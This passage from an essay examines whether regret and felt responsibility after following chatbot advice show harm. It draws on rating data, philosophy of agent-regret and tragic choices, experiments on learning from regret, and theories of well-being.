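The low ratings also come partly from counting regret as a sign of harm, since people who tell a chatbot they regret following its advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The ratings therefore can't show how much approval falls when advice turns out badly, because users who were harmed but didn't mind or didn't notice could be missing from the right-hand column.

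Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so users may have liked the rest and only tolerated the risky part. The experiments on flattery are stronger evidence that people prefer some kinds of harmful advice, because the researchers chose at random who received it.

Companies may use such ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful as the others. At least for these artificial prompts, this kind of training would neither make chatbots much more harmful in this respect nor correct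 the problem.

### Regret that never reaches the chat

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could see regret only if the user returned to the same chat and mentioned it. They would have missed anyone who opened a new chat, complained to a friend or stopped using Claude. They therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably too low.

The size of the error depends on the decision. Suppose that 1,000 people send a message written by a chatbot, another 1,000 take a job it recommended, and 200 in each group come to regret it. A person whose message has just caused an argument may go back to the chatbot within minutes to ask what to say next. If half of those with regrets do this, the records contain 100 cases. A person who regrets a job after a year has little reason to look for the old conversation. If 1 in 50 does, the records contain 4 cases. Messages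 would then seem to cause 25 times as many regrets as jobs, although 200 people in each group had regrets.

The records could instead overstate the rate of regret. Users whose messages worked may have no reason to return, while those whose messages went badly need more help. The people who come back would then regret their messages more often than senders overall. So the records are useful for learning what regret after AI advice can look like, but not for estimating how common it is.

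Surveys can reach people who never return to the chat. A useful survey would ask about a particular decision, because someone can be satisfied with chatbots in general and still regret following one piece of advice. It would also ask what the person would have done without the chatbot and how responsible they feel for the choice. Contacting people before they decide and again a year later would be better still, because regret may distort their memories, as it may with patients.

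Even a good survey would miss the regret that the man in the earlier example would feel if he learned the truth about his brother. To find cases like his, researchers would have to check whether the beliefs people acted on were true.

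## Is relief from responsibility itself a benefit?

Relief from responsibility might be worth having even when an adviser doesn't improve people's choices. Suppose that Ruth and Maya have the same two job offers as the woman in the earlier example, ask the same chatbot, and both take the job at the engineering firm. The firm loses its main client, and both learn that the insurer would have suited them much better. Ruth sees the choice as her own and spends many evenings regretting it, while Maya sees it as the chatbot's and seldom thinks about it.

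Both women ended up in the same bad job, so the chatbot did not get Maya a better job than Ruth's. But Maya has had a less miserable year, and that seems worth something. How much it is worth depends on whether regret would have benefited her or anyone else, and on what makes a life go well.

### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that it can be right to spare people responsibility for tragic choices. He calls a choice tragic when it involves a moral conflict that no amount of thought can resolve, so the person has to sacrifice one obligation or value to another. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients.

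Danaher borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then finds that the date was a Saturday, he gives up his first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor still feels that she owed something to the patient she let die, even if she could not have chosen better.

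Some philosophers deny that duties can really conflict, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible or because one duty always outweighs the other. Danaher thinks his argument can hold even if they are correct, because a doctor who is merely unsure how to weigh two lives will still wonder afterwards whether she got it right.

People can cope by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, or by making the choice and living with the guilt. They can also delegate the choice to another person, but that person may suffer instead. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatizing posts so that other users don't have to. He assumes that today's machines feel no such distress, so delegating to one could remove the burden instead of moving it. This works only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result. Hospital managers who let a machine divide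 their budget gain little if they blame themselves as much as before.

Danaher's argument for delegation covers only tragic choices, and only machines that are reliable and take the competing values into account. He also worries that people who delegate too often will lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

The argument fits Ruth and Maya much less well than it fits the parents of dying newborns, some of whom told Botti and colleagues about their guilt. Choosing between two jobs is usually more like choosing between Aruba and New York. The insurer was also clearly the better choice for both women, so a good adviser could have spared them the mistake as well as the regret. The case for relief is stronger when two jobs are about equally good, because no adviser could have done much better.

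### Answering for the decision to delegate

Someone who delegates a choice has still chosen to delegate it. Danaher discusses a strong version of this objection by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people keep all of their responsibility when they delegate. The hospital managers would have been responsible for the result if they had divided up the budget themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that.

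Danaher agrees that people can be responsible for the decision to delegate, but he denies that they are just as responsible for what follows. Delegating can be the right thing to do even if the delegate's decision turns out badly. When two farmers can't agree on how to divide a field, they do well to appoint an arbitrator so that they no longer have to decide where the boundary goes. Danaher also thinks that people who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame anyone for passing one on. Finally, he argues that it is often unfair to hold people responsible for tragic choices at all, so those who delegate don't escape anything they deserved.

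The farmers example is convincing, but it gives us reason to excuse only people who took some care in choosing whom to ask. The last argument seems to prove less than Danaher needs. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then a doctor who makes it herself deserves relief as much as one who leaves it to a machine. The machine may just make it easier for the second doctor to stop blaming herself. Danaher might accept this, since he hopes that machines will help break the habit of blaming people for such choices.

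Neither argument helps Maya much. The farmers agreed to accept the arbitrator's decision, but Maya was free to ignore the chatbot. If she feels that it chose for her, her relief depends partly on a mistake about who decided.

### Regret as a fitting response

Danaher suggests that if delegation to a machine causes serious harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. Williams thought that money from a fund could not always replace what the person who caused the harm feels moved to do. Sussman (2014) explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that Williams imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may wish the accident had never happened, but the driver will also want to apologize and make amends himself. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, the regret of the person whose act it was, and thought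 it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel it.

If Williams was right, Maya's relief may have a downside. Suppose that each woman's husband gave up a good job so that she could join the engineering firm. Ruth feels that she owes her husband something and offers to move back. Maya feels sorry for hers, but only as she might for a neighbor with the same bad luck. Maya's husband would probably prefer Ruth's reaction. Frith likewise argues that feeling responsible is important for social cohesion, even if the feeling may be mistaken.

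Sussman thinks Williams overstated his case. Some irrational feelings may be signs of a good character, so the fact that we would be disturbed by a driver who felt nothing doesn't show that self-reproach is rational. Sussman still defends agent-regret as rational, but for a different reason: luck makes personal antagonism unavoidable in human life. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* defends it as part of a social practice that helps people deal with bad luck. Both defenses seem to apply mainly when someone else has been hurt, so they give Ruth a reason to make amends to her husband but not much reason to lie awake over her own lost prospects.

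The best reply to Williams may be that the driver should feel horror and sadness but not regret. *Regret* (Lewis, 2025) reviews a book of the same name by the philosopher Paddy McQueen, who holds that regret is fitting only when people have made a mistake in deciding. By a mistake he means acting in a way that their own values and easily available information did not justify, and the driver did not do that.

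On this view, it matters how Ruth and Maya decided. If nobody could have foreseen that the client would leave, Ruth's regret is misplaced and Maya is better off without it. But if a few minutes of reading would have shown them that the client was already leaving, both made a mistake, and Maya lacks a feeling she ought to have. McQueen's account explains why a cheerful driver would shock us, though it is less clear why a driver who made no mistake should want to apologize when a bystander does not.

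Even a fitting feeling can be worth relieving. Grief is a fitting response to a death, but that doesn't mean a widow should refuse comfort. Even if Williams is right that the driver should feel agent-regret, the driver's friends may still be right to try to ease it.

### Learning from regret

Regret might also be useful to the person who feels it. *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* (O’Connor, McCormack and Feeney, 2014) tested whether children who feel regret are more likely to correct a bad choice. In the first of four experiments, 78 children aged five, seven or nine chose between two boxes and won the one token inside. They then saw that the other box held ten tokens and said whether this made them feel sadder, happier or the same. They also chose between two boxes that held one token each. Children were counted as feeling regret if they felt sadder only when they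 had missed the ten tokens.

The next day, the researchers told the children that the prizes were in the same boxes as before. The children could keep each box they had chosen or pay one token to switch, so switching made sense only where the other box held ten tokens. Of the 48 children who had felt regret, 33 (69%) switched in exactly those cases, compared with 5 of the 30 who had not (17%).

Much of this difference could be due to age, because most of the five-year-olds felt no regret and nearly all of the nine-year-olds did. Among the seven-year-olds, 14 of the 19 who felt regret switched sensibly, compared with 4 of the 9 who didn't, a gap that chance could explain. In two further experiments with children aged six and seven, the link between regret and choosing well remained after the researchers accounted for age and verbal ability. But they could not randomly assign children to be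 capable of regret. Those who felt it may simply have been better at comparing what they got with what they missed, which would help them choose well even if the pain of regret had no effect.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015) had 105 Italian students play blackjack, in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. They rigged the game so that everyone reached 18. Ninety students sensibly stopped there, and all of them lost to the dealer's 19. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half that the next card would have been a 2, which would have won the game, and showed the other half an 8, which would have lost it anyway.

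In the next round, the students reached 18 again. Of those who had missed the winning card, 44% now took another card, compared with 24% of the others. The students who missed the winning card had made the right decision the first time, but many chose differently the second time because it had turned out badly.

In a second experiment, other students played the same first round of blackjack and then a different game, in which they turned over cards for money and lost everything if they found the black queen. The best strategy was to stop after about five cards. Students who had missed a winning card at blackjack turned over 7.0 cards on average, compared with 6.2 for those who would have lost anyway and 6.0 for those who had not played blackjack. If regret had made them more afraid of future regret, we would expect them to have stopped sooner. Marcatto and colleagues conclude that people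 simply avoid repeating a decision they have regretted.

The groups were small, and the result of the first experiment was only just statistically significant. But because participants were assigned at random, these experiments are better evidence that regret itself changes what people do than the study of children is. Both studies suggest that people who feel regret tend to choose differently next time. Choosing differently is useful when the same box will hold the ten tokens again, but harmful when the bad result was luck. Ruth might learn to ask a small firm about its clients, or she might avoid small firms altogether and miss one that would suit her.

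Maya could also learn from what happened without feeling regret. Stachowicz and Idzikowska's experiment suggests that knowing advice turned out badly may be enough to make people avoid the adviser. Lewis doubts that teaching people lessons distinguishes regret from other painful feelings, since fear and disgust also help people remember what to avoid. *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* argues that regret matters for more than improving future decisions.

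Lewis thinks that regret mainly moves people to undo what they did. Someone who regrets a tattoo will first try to have it removed, and may cover it up if removal costs too much. If Lewis is right, relief could leave Maya worse off even if she never faces a similar choice. Regret might lead Ruth to call the insurer and ask whether the job is still open, while Maya stays where she is. Ruth could then end up with a better outcome than Maya, although they started with the same one.

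### Being glad later

People often use the feelings they expect to have later as a guide to what to do now. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between two jobs. One pays very well but takes eighty hours a week, and the other pays less but leaves time for family. Someone who realizes she would be glad to have taken the second job seems to have a good reason to take it.

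Harman shows that this reasoning can fail even when the later feeling is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. She would be right to be glad, but she should still wait until she is older. She need not have been deceived to feel this way later. She will prefer a life with this child because she loves it, but she doesn't have that reason before the child exists. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad to have a different child later.

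The same can happen with a job. If Maya marries a colleague from the engineering firm and they have a daughter, she may reasonably be glad she took the job, but it would still have been a bad choice given everything she cared about at the time. She might have become equally fond of a family she started with someone from the insurer.

Asking people how glad they are doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. If she has a fifth child, she and the other four will be considerably worse off. But she will be gladder to have had the child than she would have been to have decided against it, because love is stronger than satisfaction at having been prudent.

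The best reply is Harman's own point that being glad later is usually good evidence of a good choice, because people are usually glad for the same reasons that made the choice good. If she works on a paper instead of going to the movies, the benefits of having worked explain both why she should do it and why she will be glad. The evidence is weaker when the gladness comes from misleading information, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. So a lack of regret is better evidence that someone chose the right phone than that she chose the right career, since a career can change whom she loves and what she is like.

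Responsibility shifting weakens the evidence in a similar way, because Maya's lack of regret doesn't come from anything good about the job. But it doesn't necessarily change which job she would rather have taken. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to the alternative, whether or not one feels happy about it. Maya could feel no regret and still not be glad in this sense, because she would rather have joined the insurer. Asking her which job she would rather have taken may therefore reveal more than asking whether she regrets her choice.

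### What three theories of well-being imply

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's life go well. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* distinguishes theories based on people's desires from other theories. One of the others, hedonism, holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Another holds that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and running one's own life, are good for people whether or not they want them.

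A hedonist will say that Maya is better off than Ruth, as long as Maya's relief doesn't lead to more pain later. But this comparison covers only a choice that went badly, and leaves out the pride Maya might have lost if it had gone well. In the earlier model, people who choose alone have a mean regret of 2.4 and a mean pride of 3.6, because 60% of them take the better option. The useless adviser reduces regret by 1.2 and pride by 1.8. The average user gains only if a point of regret hurts more than one and a half times as much as a point of pride pleases. That may well be true of people who dread regret, but a hedonist can't assume this.

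If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the answer depends on Maya's desires. She and Ruth both wanted a job that suited them, and neither got one. If Maya also wanted peace of mind, she has something that Ruth lacks. But she may also have wanted to make her own decisions, like the students who disliked deciding about a dying newborn but still did not want to leave the decision to the doctors. If the chatbot in effect decided for her, that desire went unsatisfied.

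A desire-based theory also makes it harder to maintain Harman's distinction between being glad of a choice and having chosen well. She notes that, on such a theory, a choice is right partly because the person's desires will be satisfied. A chatbot could then make Maya well off by persuading her to want only what the engineering job offers, without finding her a better job. A defender of the theory could avoid this result by giving more weight to the desires Maya had before the conversation.

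If running one's own life is good in itself, it matters why Maya feels less responsible. If she thought about the two jobs as carefully as Ruth did, she ran her life just as much and is only mistaken about who chose. If she accepted the recommendation without reading the reasons, she gave up some control, and her relief has to make up for that. Relief still counts for something if freedom from pain is also good in itself. Delegating can also be a way of running one's life, for instance when someone leaves her investments to a broker to have more time for her children.

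Relief can be a benefit under all three theories, though they differ on what may outweigh it. None of them implies that the relief made the engineering job better for Maya. A single regret score combines the separate effects of relief and a better choice. For the three advisers in the earlier model, the table first shows how mean regret would change if users made different choices but still felt fully responsible, then adds the effect of feeling less responsible.

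| | Change due to different choices | Change due to lower felt responsibility | Total change in mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful adviser | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Useless adviser | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Harmful adviser | +1.2 | −2.4 | −1.2 |

How good each adviser is overall depends on how much relief is worth. If one point of regret cancels out one point of an option's value, and we ignore pride, people who choose alone average 5.2 (7.6 minus 2.4). Users of the harmful adviser also average 5.2 (6.4 minus 1.2), because their relief exactly makes up for their worse choices. If regret counts only half as much, people who choose alone average 6.4 and users of the harmful adviser 5.8, so the adviser leaves its users worse off. Readers can apply their own weight if researchers report the changes in option value and regret separately, but not if researchers report only that mean regret fell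 by 1.2.
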